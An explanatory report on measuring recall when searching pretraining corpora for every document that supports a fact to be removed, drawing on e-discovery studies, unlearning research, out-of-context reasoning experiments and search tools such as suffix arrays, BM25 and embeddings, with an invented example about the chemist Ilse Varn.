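# Measuring Recall When Searching Pretraining Data for Every Document That Supports a Fact

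## Why removing a fact requires knowing which documents were missed

A language model is a program that predicts text. It learns most of its information about the world from its pretraining corpus, the collection of documents, often billions of them, on which its developers first train it. Sometimes a person, a company or a regulator wants one fact, called the target fact, removed from the model. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reasons. Models memorize personal details that privacy law may entitle people to have erased, reproduce copyrighted text, and learn information that helps with malicious acts.

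Removing a fact from the data requires finding the documents that support it. A document supports the fact if it states it or gives evidence for it, under a definition that the searchers fix in advance. Any search over billions of documents will miss some supporting documents. The share it finds is its recall, which is hard to measure because the total includes documents that nobody has looked at.

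### How large a pretraining corpus is

The open corpora are the best documented. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Allen Institute for AI's open models, describes a pool of 9.97 billion documents, or 9.31 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The developers built a training mix of 3.87 billion documents and 5.93 trillion tokens from that pool. Web pages make up 76% of the mix by tokens, academic PDFs 14% and code 7%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04%, so deleting a person's Wikipedia article removes almost none of the text in which that person might appear.

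The mix also repeats code files because the developers gave code extra weight. It holds 526 million code files, while the pool has only 167 million. The model can therefore train on a single overlooked code file about three times.

This mix is still in use. *SwaFlow* (2026) describes a new suite of models trained on it. The paper puts the mix at 6.35 trillion tokens because it splits words differently, which is one reason to count documents here instead of tokens. Other collections are bigger. In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) released about 30 trillion tokens in some 29 billion documents, covering nearly 200 languages. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) presents 2.44 billion documents in the 22 scheduled languages of India, all translated from English. If an English page supports the target fact, there may also be a Tamil translation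 that an English keyword search will not find.

### Filtering, retraining and unlearning

Developers can filter the corpus before training by deleting documents so that the model never sees them. They all already do this to improve quality. Oepen and colleagues, for instance, extract the text from web pages, identify its language, remove duplicates, score the remaining documents and keep the better ones. A quality filter can misjudge many pages without much harm to the result. A filter meant to remove one fact has far less room for error, because the model can still learn the fact from any page the filter misses.

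Once the model exists, developers can retrain it without the chosen documents. In the notation of Qiu and colleagues, the full dataset D splits into an unlearn set D_u, which contains the documents to remove, and a retain set D_r, which contains everything else. The retrained model M_r is trained on D_r alone. Retraining a large model this way is usually too expensive. SISA reduces the cost by dividing the data into parts and saving copies of the model during training, so that retraining can restart from a copy that the unwanted documents never influenced. So far researchers have applied it mainly to training that happens after pretraining. Retraining guarantees that the new model has not encountered the unlearn set, but a supporting document that nobody listed stays in D_r, and the model trains on it again.

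Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it lacked certain data or knowledge. One simple method, gradient ascent, adjusts the model's parameters to make a chosen set of text, the unlearn set, less probable. That set need not include every document behind the knowledge, or even come from the training corpus. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, tried to stop three code models from suggesting outdated library functions. They started from 145 pairs of old and new functions, collected code from public repositories, and had each model complete every snippet five times. They kept a snippet only if the model produced the old function. They collected more than 7,000 cases this way, without searching for the training files behind the outdated suggestions.

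Filtering and retraining need a list of documents. Unlearning can begin without one, but the list still matters for defining success. The classical standard is that the unlearned model should behave like M_r, the model retrained without the unlearn set. Suppose 9,000 documents support a fact and the unlearn set contains 900 of them. M_r has then trained on the other 8,100 and may well know the fact, in which case an unlearned model that imitated M_r perfectly would know it too. Qiu and colleagues point out that M_r is rarely available for comparison, so researchers instead test whether the model still shows signs of the unwanted content.

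### The same problem in litigation

For decades, lawyers have had to search large collections for everything relevant and defend the result. In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand that the other hand over documents that bear on the dispute. This is called discovery, or electronic discovery when the documents are emails and files. Oard and Webber (2013) stress in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* that the party holding the documents does the searching, while the party that wants them cannot see the collection. An outsider who asks an AI developer to remove a fact is in much the same position as the party that wants the documents. Courts can penalize the searching party for handing over too little or for including too much irrelevant material. They expect a reasonable effort in proportion to the stakes, not perfection.

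At first, junior lawyers read everything. Oard and Webber cite an industry average of 50 to 60 documents an hour; at 50, a billion documents would take 10,000 people a year of full-time work. Keyword search came next, to reduce the number of documents people had to read. Then came technology-assisted review, in which a classifier trained on reviewers' decisions selects or ranks documents for reading. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, report that courts in the United States, Ireland, the United Kingdom and Australia have approved it. Their own 2011 experiment found two such methods at least as effective as reading everything, for a tiny fraction of the effort, though they add that most of the methods entered in public evaluations did worse. The parties still argue about which process counts as reasonable and whether it reached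 a reasonable result.

### Lawyers who thought they had found 75%

The classic evidence that searchers cannot judge what they have missed comes from *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985). Blair and Maron studied the defense in a large corporate lawsuit, which had just under 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) in STAIRS, an IBM program that searched the full text for combinations of words. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) later identified the case as a $237 million dispute over the construction of the Bay Area Rapid Transit system.

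The two principal defense lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew both the case and the software turned the requests into queries and sent back what they found. The lawyers rated each document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for as many further searches as they liked. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results were satisfactory, meaning that the lawyer believed they included more than 75% of the relevant documents.

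Then the researchers measured what the searches had missed. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so a random sample of the whole collection would have had to be unmanageably large. Instead, they sampled where they expected to find missed documents. For example, if the successful query required four terms together, they looked at documents with three of the terms but not the fourth, then at documents with two, and so on through 14 combinations. They mixed these samples into the lawyers' ordinary work, so the lawyers rated them without knowing what they were.

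Blair and Maron scored 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their procedure. On average, 79% of the documents a search retrieved were relevant, but the search found only 20% of the relevant documents. Recall ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%, and only one search exceeded the lawyers' 75% threshold.

The 20% figure, like the others, is a ceiling on recall because the researchers sampled only the promising parts of the collection. They wrote of the remaining relevant documents that "we may not have found even half of them". Careless rating does not explain the gap, since the ratings barely changed when the researchers gave the lawyers the same documents again without telling them. The paralegals were not clearly at fault either. On five requests the lawyers ran the searches themselves and averaged 15.2% recall, against 10.7% for the paralegals, but the difference was not statistically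 significant.

The searches missed documents that used different words from the query. Searchers looking for documents about an accident used the word "accident", but the people who might have been to blame for it had written about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". Some documents discussed only the technical causes and mentioned neither the accident nor anyone involved. For another request, the paralegals had used three key terms, and the researchers found 26 more that led to relevant documents. They traced one device through five names, spent over 40 hours on it, and stopped because they ran out of time.

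The lawyers saw only the documents the search returned, and four out of five of those were useful. Blair calls their mistake the "fallacy of abundance," a term he borrows from the information scientist Don Swanson. A search that turns up plenty of useful material creates the impression that little has been missed.

Gerard Salton, a leading figure in information retrieval, objected that the recall in the STAIRS lawsuit was typical of working systems, and even rather good. His objection defends STAIRS but doesn't change the gap between what the lawyers believed they had found and what they had actually found. The 20% recall figure is less likely to hold across searches. Grossman and Cormack cite later American government-run tests in which keyword searches averaged 57% recall in 2006, 22% in 2007 and 24% in 2008. The overconfidence does seem to recur, as in a 2009 experiment by Maureen Dostert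 and Diane Kelly, which Grossman and Cormack also cite. Most participants thought they had found 51 to 60% of the relevant documents, when average recall was 7%.

Blair and Maron also argued that recall gets worse as a collection grows, because searchers add terms to keep the results down to a readable number. In their example, a query requires five terms, the searcher has a 0.7 chance of thinking of each one, and each has a 0.7 chance of appearing in a given relevant document. If all of these chances are independent, the query retrieves that document with probability 0.7^10, or 2.8%. This estimate is probably too low, because real words tend to occur together, and a modern classifier does not need to combine search terms. But someone still has to check the results, and a corpus of a billion documents is 25,000 times the size of theirs.

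### Four cells, one of them unknown

The rest of this report uses an invented example in which the target fact is that the chemist Ilse Varn was born in Lorvik. The pretraining corpus holds one billion documents, which is modest by current standards. A search flags 10,000 documents as possibly supporting the fact (the flagged set). A judge, the person or model that decides whether a document supports the fact, reviews all 10,000 and accepts 900. The documents that the search did not flag are the unflagged pool, which lawyers call the null set or discard pile.

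| | Supports the fact | Does not support it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | a = 900 | b = 9,100 | 10,000 |
| **Unflagged** | c = unknown | d = 999,990,000 − c | 999,990,000 |
| **Total** | 900 + c | 999,999,100 − c | 1,000,000,000 |

Four measures follow from the table:

- Recall is the share of all supporting documents that the search found: a / (a + c), here 900 / (900 + c).
- Precision is the share of flagged documents that support the fact: a / (a + b), here 900 / 10,000, or 9%.
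- Prevalence, or richness in legal work, is the share of the whole corpus that supports the fact: (a + c) / (a + b + c + d), here (900 + c) / 1,000,000,000.
- Elusion is the share of the unflagged pool that supports the fact: c / (c + d), here c / 999,990,000.

Only precision is known so far, and it is much lower than the lawyers' 79%. We can't infer c from either figure, because the formula for precision doesn't include c. The other three quantities all depend on c.

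Recall also depends on which stages of the work it covers. Grossman and Cormack note that if a keyword search finds 70% of the relevant documents and reviewers then recognize 70% of those, the whole process has a recall of 49%. In the example, recall refers to the search alone, and we assume for now that the judge makes no mistakes.

Elusion looks like the easiest of the three to get at, because anyone can label a random sample of the unflagged pool (an elusion test). Oard and Webber warn that in a large collection with few relevant documents, a search could find nothing relevant at all and still have low elusion. Three possible values of c show how strongly that applies here:

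| Missed documents (c) | Recall | Elusion | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 900 | 50% | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 556,000 |
| 8,100 | 10% | 1 in 123,000 | 1 in 111,000 |

In the worst of these cases, the search has missed nine out of ten supporting documents, even though more than 99.999% of the unflagged pool has nothing to do with Varn's birthplace. The missed documents may also be unlike the 900 that the search found. Many could be indirect mentions, such as a page that never gives her name, much as the memos about the "difficulty" never mentioned an accident. So we can't use the 900 to estimate how many of the other 999,990,000 documents also support the fact that Ilse Varn was born in Lorvik.

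## What counts as a document that supports a fact

Recall is the share of all supporting documents that a search finds, so it can't be calculated until someone decides which documents count as support. Suppose that, of the 900 documents the judge accepted in the search for Ilse Varn's birthplace, 840 state outright that she was born in Lorvik and 60 only let a reader infer it. Suppose also that the whole corpus holds 1,000 documents of the first kind and 2,000 of the second. If only outright statements count, the search found 840 of 1,000, a recall of 84%. If both kinds count, the same search found 900 of 3,000, a recall of 30%.

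### Six kinds of support

| Kind of support | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | "Ilse Varn was born in Lorvik." |
| Alias, pronoun or description | "The chemist who discovered ostrine was born in Lorvik." |
| Paraphrase, translation or table | "Ilse Varn kam in Lorvik zur Welt." |
| Implication given common knowledge | "Mrs. Varn went into labor in the Lorvik post office, and Ilse arrived before the doctor did." |
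| Two documents that imply the fact only together | "Varn was born in the same town as the painter Oskar Brenn." (Another document gives Brenn's birthplace as Lorvik.) |
| Statistical traces spread over many documents | "Varn spent the summer of 1931 with her cousins in Lorvik." |

A keyword search for "Varn" and "Lorvik" finds the plain statement but misses the sentence about ostrine. A judge will accept the ostrine sentence only if they know who discovered ostrine or can find out from the rest of the page. Many pages name a person once and then use "she", so judges need to read whole documents rather than single sentences.

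The German sentence means the same as the plain statement, but the two share no run of more than two words. "Ilse Varn was born in Trieste" shares a run of five words with the plain statement and contradicts it. Matching text is still a common way to decide whether something was in the training data. For example, Llama 3's developers looked for shared runs of eight tokens to find test questions that had leaked into training.

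Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested how well such matching works for removal. They pretrained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages whose second half a model could reproduce when given the first. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages and trained new models from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them. Stricter filters, which also deleted text that shared only part of a passage, reduced this to about 1%. Some of the passages that models could still complete had near-duplicates in the data or overlapped with it in shorter pieces. Others were simple patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen them. These results concern exact wording, and a fact can be worded in far more ways than a passage has near-copies.

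The post office sentence supports the fact for any reader who knows what going into labor means. Other inferences are less certain. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chief executive whose job title never appears in the text. The text may instead describe the person overseeing operations, attending board meetings or signing executive decisions, and these clues differ in strength.

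A usable definition therefore has to fix what background knowledge the judge may bring and how sure the judge must be. One way to write it is that document x supports fact F if

P(F | background, x) ≥ t,

where P is the probability that a careful reader would give F after reading x, and t is a threshold chosen in advance. With t at 0.95, the post office sentence qualifies and the summer of 1931 does not. If any increase in probability is enough, the summer visit qualifies too, along with every page that places one of Varn's relatives near Lorvik, and the number of supporting documents could grow many times over.

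The choice of background knowledge matters just as much. If Oskar Brenn were as famous as Picasso, his birthplace would be common knowledge, and the sentence about the same town would support the fact by itself.

### Documents that support the fact only together

Document A puts Varn and Brenn in the same town, and document B gives Brenn's birthplace. A judge who reads one document at a time rejects both, because A doesn't name the town and B doesn't mention Varn. A search could therefore reach 100% recall on the documents this judge accepts without finding either document.

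Even if A and B count as supporting documents, recall doesn't measure whether the fact can still be deduced after deletion. Suppose 3 documents contain A's information and 40,000 contain B's. Deleting only the 3 makes the deduction impossible, though recall is just 3 in 40,003, or less than 0.01%. The deduction is still possible if one document of each kind remains, even though recall is then 40,001 in 40,003, or 99.995%.

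What matters is which combinations survive. A *minimal supporting set* is a set of documents that together support the fact, but no longer do so if we take any one of them away. A plain statement is a minimal supporting set with one member. A and B form one with two members, and the corpus just described contains 120,000 such pairs. If D_u is the set of documents to remove, as before, then removal has to satisfy

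D_u ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every minimal supporting set S.

The removed documents must include at least one member of every minimal supporting set. The remaining documents then can't support the fact, because any collection that supports it contains a minimal supporting set. This assumes that adding documents never weakens the case for the fact. That isn't always true, since a new document might contradict it.

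Finding every document that supports a fact is a different target from removing the fact. To remove it, we must delete every document that supports it on its own, so recall for those documents has to reach 100%. For pairs that support the fact only together, we can delete either side, and the choice affects what else the model loses. Deleting the 40,000 documents about Brenn would also remove most of what the corpus contains about a painter nobody asked the model to forget.

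Suppose 1,000 documents contain statistical traces that place Varn in Lorvik as a small child, and any 100 of them, but no fewer, would convince a careful reader. Every group of 100 is then a minimal supporting set, and there are more than 10^139 such groups, too many to list. To break them all, at least 901 documents must be removed so that no more than 99 remain, which requires recall of at least 90.1% over the traces. Real evidence has no such sharp cutoff, and each deletion would lower a reader's confidence a little.

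Labeling documents one by one doesn't reveal these sets, because a judge who doesn't know about B has no reason to flag A when it appears in a random sample.

### Whether models put scattered evidence together

Minimal supporting sets of several documents matter only if a language model can combine the documents. Researchers call this ability *out-of-context reasoning*. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, defines it as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning doesn't appear in the model's context. The model may do the reasoning during training or internally as it answers.

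In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could recover a censored fact from hints in other documents. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, meaning they trained the finished models further on a small dataset. In one of their five tasks, the dataset gave distances between known cities and a place labeled, for example, "City 50337", which was really Paris. A single distance only puts the place somewhere on a circle around the known city, but several distances together determine its location. They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away so that the model couldn't just name a nearby one, and added noise to the distances so that it couldn't match them to ones it had memorized.

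Researchers trained ten copies of GPT-3.5 on 5,045 documents for each of five hidden cities. When asked which city a label stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time. They also put 57% probability on the right local food when the wrong options came from neighboring countries, although no training document mentioned food.

In another task, each piece of evidence was very weak. Models were trained on the results of coin flips, and researchers tested whether they could tell a coin that lands heads 80% of the time from one that does so 70% of the time. A single head is only 1.14 times as likely from the 80% coin, and telling the two apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models often gave wrong answers, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently put more probability on 80%. This difference let the researchers correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all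 8 GPT-4 models.

GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both. GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of the training documents in its prompt than it did after training on them, which suggests that the models drew the inference during training and not when they answered.

These datasets were much more concentrated than a pretraining corpus. Each hidden city had thousands of documents in one narrow format, with no irrelevant documents among them. Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to piece together complex, dangerous knowledge this way. Working out Varn's birthplace takes far less reasoning, but there would be fewer hints, mixed in with a billion other documents. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so its failures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

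In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested something very close to the case of A and B. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts in separate documents, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. Then they asked the models where Russ's spouse was born. The models usually answered correctly when they wrote out the intermediate step, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately, even though they had learned both facts.

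Immediate answers improved when both facts appeared in the same document or when the model already knew one of them from pretraining. In the second case, Llama 3 8B learned a fictional person's favorite programming language and had to answer questions about that language, such as who created it. It recalled the new fact more than 99% of the time and the old one about 65% of the time, and it answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly.

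If Brenn's birthplace is well known, a model trained on A may sometimes name Lorvik immediately. If both facts are obscure, the model may have to reason in writing first, but current models do this routinely, so a removal that only prevents the immediate answer is of little use.

Balesni and colleagues also explain that they invented their facts because pretraining corpora are very difficult to filter. Models sometimes answer two-step questions about real people correctly, but researchers can't rule out that a document in the corpus directly states the answer.

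Later work has found more things that models pick up in this way. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) summarizes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to make risky choices could then describe themselves as risky. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues tested chains such as a < b and b < c, which the models saw only in training, and found that performance changed with the task's complexity.

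*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies models that use facts from earlier training data to explain examples they see later. It proposes that the same ability explains an older finding, that models learn more from sources that the rest of their training data show to be reliable. If pretraining works this way too, how much a model learns from a page about Varn depends partly on pages that never mention her. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trace both correct inferences and hallucinations from new facts to a single mechanism. A model might therefore come to associate Varn with Lorvik through documents that don't imply any link between them. Most of this evidence comes from fine-tuning on small, purpose-built datasets.

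### Deep unlearning

The same problem arises in unlearning, with facts instead of documents. If a model forgets the target fact but keeps others that imply it, anyone can ask the model for those facts and deduce the target. *Deep unlearning* means removing enough facts that no one can deduce the target from those that remain.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give a formal definition. Let K be the set of facts the model knows and U the facts that an unlearning method removes. The *deductive closure* Ω(K \ U) contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them under a fixed list of rules. The method has deeply unlearned a target fact k if

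k ∉ Ω(K \ U).

In one deep unlearning example, the target fact is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. This can be deduced from the facts that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross, so at least one of those must also be unlearned. A *minimal deep unlearning set* is a set U that blocks every deduction of the target and contains no unnecessary facts. It includes at least one fact from every minimal supporting set, and a target may have many such sets.

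Wu and colleagues built a fictional family network of 100 people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules of deduction. They trained four models on it and tried four unlearning methods on 55 target facts, one at a time. Gradient ascent could suppress the target itself with little other damage. Deep unlearning was harder because a single target could require removing more than ten facts. No method that removed 80% of a minimal deep unlearning set kept 80% of the other facts, and the best kept 77%.

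Wu and colleagues call the removed share of the set "recall", which is a different measure from the recall of a search. Even 80% is a lenient standard because, by the definition of a minimal set, leaving one of its facts in place makes the target deducible again, unless the method also damaged something else that the deduction needs.

Fixed rules also miss weaker evidence, so Wei and colleagues had another language model rate from 0 to 5 how far the target fact could still be inferred. They took 200 real facts for each of two models and collected the related facts that the model retained after unlearning. When the judge could use these related facts, the measured success of unlearning was at least 20% lower in most cases than when only the target was tested, and more than 30% lower in over half of the settings.

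One target fact was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. After unlearning, the model was not confident in this fact, but it retained two related ones, that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the target from these two facts. They make it likely but don't prove it, since owners hire more than one architect. Whether this counts as a failure of unlearning depends on the threshold t.

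Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, turned the idea into a method. They search the model for chains of facts that connect the subject of the target fact to its object, and discard chains that don't support it. Then they compute a *minimum cut*, which is the set of facts with the lowest total model confidence that would break every remaining chain if removed. This favors keeping the facts the model knows best. They tested the method on 100 facts from the Harry Potter books. The table gives the results for one unlearning method on Gemma 4 31B.

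| Facts unlearned | Disruption of supporting chains (0 = none, 1 = all broken) | Nearby facts with unchanged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.39 | 93% |
| Target and every supporting fact found | 1.00 | 20% |
| Target and a minimum cut | 0.58 | 84% |

On the other model, Qwen3.5-27B, the minimum cut did better, with a score of 0.88 and 89% of nearby answers unchanged.

A cut breaks only the chains the search has found, so recall is a problem here too. On Gemma, the search ended with 1,376 valid chains, while a reference graph built from the books yielded 2,794. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of targets on Qwen from 50 to 200, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.73, and they suspect missed chains were part of the reason.

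Someone who filters a corpus faces the same choice but has more work to do, because each fact to be removed has its own supporting documents. To remove Brenn's birthplace, they must find all 40,000 documents that state it, plus any that imply it. Only three documents support the link between Varn and Brenn, but they are easy to miss among a billion.

### Entailment and influence

So far, support has been something that a reader can work out from the text. A document *entails* the fact if a reader with the agreed background can conclude the fact from it. Entailment in this sense depends on the text and the background, and not on any model. A document *influences* the model's belief if training on it changes how likely the model is to give the fact. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, describe a general measure of this kind, called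 cross-influence. Applied to Varn's birthplace, the influence of document x is

Pr[a model trained on D answers "Lorvik"] − Pr[a model trained on D without x answers "Lorvik"],

where D is the full training data and the probabilities cover the randomness of training.

A document can entail the fact and have almost no influence. Suppose two documents in the corpus plainly state the fact, and either one is enough to teach it to the model. Each has zero influence because the model still learns the fact when only that document is removed, but it doesn't learn the fact if both are removed. If 1,000 documents plainly stated the fact, a search that ranked documents by individual influence might put all of them near the bottom. Influence, like entailment, therefore sometimes has to be measured for sets of documents.

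A document can also influence the model's answer without entailing the fact. A travel guide to Lorvik might make the model more likely to answer "Lorvik" just by exposing it to the name. A page saying that Varn was not born there might do the same by mentioning the two names together.

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) examines this gap for grammar. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, it ranks every training sentence by estimated influence and looks at the top 60,000. Some of these are direct examples of the phenomenon. Others are indirect evidence, sentences that are not examples but tend to share the phenomenon's sentence structure. For 14 of the 15 phenomena, the indirect evidence was less similar in vocabulary than the direct examples, so a search for similar words would tend to rank it lower. Experiments that trace facts to training data are needed to find out whether a fact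 about one chemist works the same way.

Entailment is the practical choice for measuring recall because a judge can check it by reading. Measuring influence requires training another model or estimating what it would have learned, and the answer can change from one model to the next. In the Varn example, the judge accepts a document if a careful reader could conclude from it alone that she was born in Lorvik. The reader's background includes general knowledge and Varn's aliases and discoveries, but not Brenn's birthplace. This definition covers plain statements, descriptions, translations, tables and the post office. It leaves out A, B and the summer of 1931, so even with 100% recall, it might still be possible to deduce her birthplace from the remaining documents.

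### Removing data and removing knowledge

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers use the word "unlearning" for two different goals. *Untraining* removes the influence of the examples in D_u, ideally producing M_r, the model retrained without D_u. *Unlearning*, in their narrower sense, treats D_u as a sample from D_all, the set of every training example of the unwanted concept or behavior. Its ideal result is a model retrained without D_all.

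The two goals coincide when D_u contains all of D_all. If D_u contains only supporting documents and D_all contains every supporting document, the search's recall is the fraction of D_all that is in D_u. When recall is low, the two goals can require very different changes to the model. Triantafillou and colleagues note that if a model hasn't memorized the examples in D_u and would have got them right after training on only the remaining data, the correct way to untrain them is to leave the model unchanged.

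The distinction also affects how to test the result. A *membership inference attack* is a method for inferring whether a given document was in the training data. If it fails on the 900 documents the search found, that is evidence of successful untraining, but the model may still give the right answer when asked where Varn was born.

Unlearning methods might in principle make up for an incomplete list by generalizing from the examples they get, but the evidence that Triantafillou and colleagues cite is discouraging. In 2024, Goel and colleagues tested methods for removing the effects of corrupted training data. Methods designed for a complete list of the corrupted examples failed badly when they received only some of them. Triantafillou and colleagues leave open when it is better to spend money on finding more of D_all and when to rely on a method that generalizes.

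Their definition also covers only cases where D_all is well defined, which excludes broad abilities such as detecting edges in images. D_all may not be well defined even for a single fact if documents support it only jointly. One reference model could be trained without the documents that link Varn to Brenn, and another without the documents that give Brenn's birthplace. If nothing else in the corpus supports the fact, neither model can deduce Varn's birthplace, but the first can still give Brenn's. Someone has to choose which model the unlearned model should resemble.

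*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) proposes a standard that doesn't depend on a list of documents. If the true answer had been different, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. In symbols,

I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where Y is the answer, θ the weights after the original training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Statistical traces matter under this standard, because if Varn had been born in another town, she would probably have spent her childhood summers somewhere else.

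Even a model that meets the standard will sometimes give the right answer, because general information can narrow the possibilities. If the model has learned that Varn came from an island with only two towns, it can name Lorvik about half the time by guessing. A correct answer alone therefore doesn't show that the search missed a supporting document.

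## How supporting documents are searched for

Nobody can read a billion documents to find the ones that support a fact, so researchers use software to pick out likely candidates. Each search method relies on a signal, such as a shared phrase or a similar meaning, and tends to miss documents that lack it.

### Exact strings

The simplest search looks for a fixed piece of text, such as "Varn was born in Lorvik". Scanning the whole corpus for every query would be too slow, so engineers build an index first. Infini-gram, a search engine for training data, uses a *suffix array*, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text running from that position to the end. All the places where the phrase occurs are then next to each other in the list. The program finds the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, which takes about 40 steps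 for a trillion positions. The distance between the two gives the number of occurrences.

This list takes up several times as much space as the text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shrinks it with the FM-index, a compressed index that biologists use to search genomes. The index stores only every 32nd entry of the list and computes the others as needed during a search. The paper compares this approach with infini-gram and with WIMBD, a toolkit for exploring training data.

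| Tool | Type of index | Text indexed | Index size relative to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIMBD | Elasticsearch, a general-purpose search engine | 35 TB | about 2 times |
| infini-gram | Suffix array | 12 TB | 6 times |
| infini-gram mini | FM-index | 46 TB | 0.44 times |

The size of the data is no longer much of an obstacle to exact search. Indexing the 46 terabytes took 50 days on one machine and would take 19 hours on 75 machines. Once the index is built, counting a short string takes less than half a second.

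An exact search finds every copy of its string but misses other wordings, such as "Varn, a native of Lorvik". Searching for any document that contains both names finds more, including the German sentence, but misses a Russian page that spells them in Cyrillic and a scanned page where text-recognition software misread "Varn" as "Vam".

OLMoTrace starts from a model's answer instead of a query. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built it to show users where the wording of an answer also occurs in 3.2 billion training documents. It works in five steps:

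1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the stretches whose words are least likely to occur together by chance, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Retrieve up to 10 snippets for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge snippets that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how many words they share with the question and answer, using BM25 (explained below).

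An average answer has 458 tokens, so the tool keeps 23 stretches and retrieves at most 10 snippets for each, or 230 in total. If 5,000 documents contain "Varn was born in Lorvik", the tool retrieves snippets from only 10 of them for that stretch. This limit is reasonable for a browsing tool, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating the results as supporting evidence for the answer.

Small changes in wording also disrupt exact matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke the match into short fragments that many files share, so for longer passages the true source no longer ranked at the top.

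### Word matching with BM25

BM25, a ranking formula from the 1990s, doesn't need the words to be in any particular order. In slightly simplified form, the score of document x for query q is

score(x, q) = Σ ln(N / n_w) · f_w (k + 1) / (f_w + k·ℓ),

where the sum runs over the words w in the query. N is the number of documents in the corpus, n_w is the number that contain w, and f_w is how often w appears in x. The factor ℓ is larger for long documents, and k is a constant, usually between 1 and 2.

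The logarithm gives rare words more weight. If "Varn" appears in 5,000 of the billion documents and "born" in 50 million, a match on "Varn" has a weight of 12.2 and a match on "born" has a weight of 3.0. The other factor rises as a word is repeated but levels off, so a page can't reach the top of the results just by repeating "born" a thousand times.

The closest published example of searching a web corpus for documents that support facts uses BM25. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) took 14,180 questions from two standard test sets, Natural Questions and SQuAD, and searched for their answers in 97.2 million educational web pages. They retrieved the 100 highest-scoring pages for each question and kept those that contained the answer as a string. A language model then read up to 256 words on either side of the answer and decided whether the passage answered the question. For Natural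 Questions, 73.9% of the questions had a page with the right string, and 66.2% still had one after the model's check. For SQuAD, the figures were 78.9% and 70.9%.

Each step can lose supporting documents. If 5,000 pages support a fact, keeping 100 limits recall to 2%. The string match drops a page that says "the last month of 1972" when the listed answer is "December 1972". The final check can reject a page that names Varn at the top and says 600 words later that "she was born in Lorvik".

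Gu and colleagues checked their "unsupported" label by testing a model trained on the same pages. The model correctly answered 0.8% of the unsupported questions in Natural Questions and 1.5% in SQuAD, compared with 19.6% and 11.4% of the supported questions. These results are encouraging, but the model was too weak for a strict test. If all its correct answers to "unsupported" questions came from pages the search had missed, and questions with missed support were as easy for it as the supported ones, then about 4% of the unsupported questions in Natural Questions and 13% in SQuAD would have had missed support. The shares would be higher if the missed facts were rarer, because the model did worse on rare facts. The test also doesn't measure how many supporting pages the search missed for questions labeled as supported.

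### Embedding search

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text. Developers train embedding models to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. A search computes an embedding u for the query and an embedding v for each document, then ranks the documents by cosine similarity, (u · v) / (|u| |v|), which is 1 when u and v point in the same direction. A paraphrase can score highly without sharing any words with the query, and so can a translation if the model handles both languages.

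An embedding is a single list of numbers, so it can't record everything in a long page. If a 3,000-word history of the Lorvik post office mentions Varn's birth once, its embedding may mostly reflect postal history. Splitting the page into passages helps, but it can separate a sentence about "Ilse" from the paragraph that gives her surname. Embeddings also tend to place "Ilse Varn was born in Trieste" close to the target fact, because the two differ only in the town.

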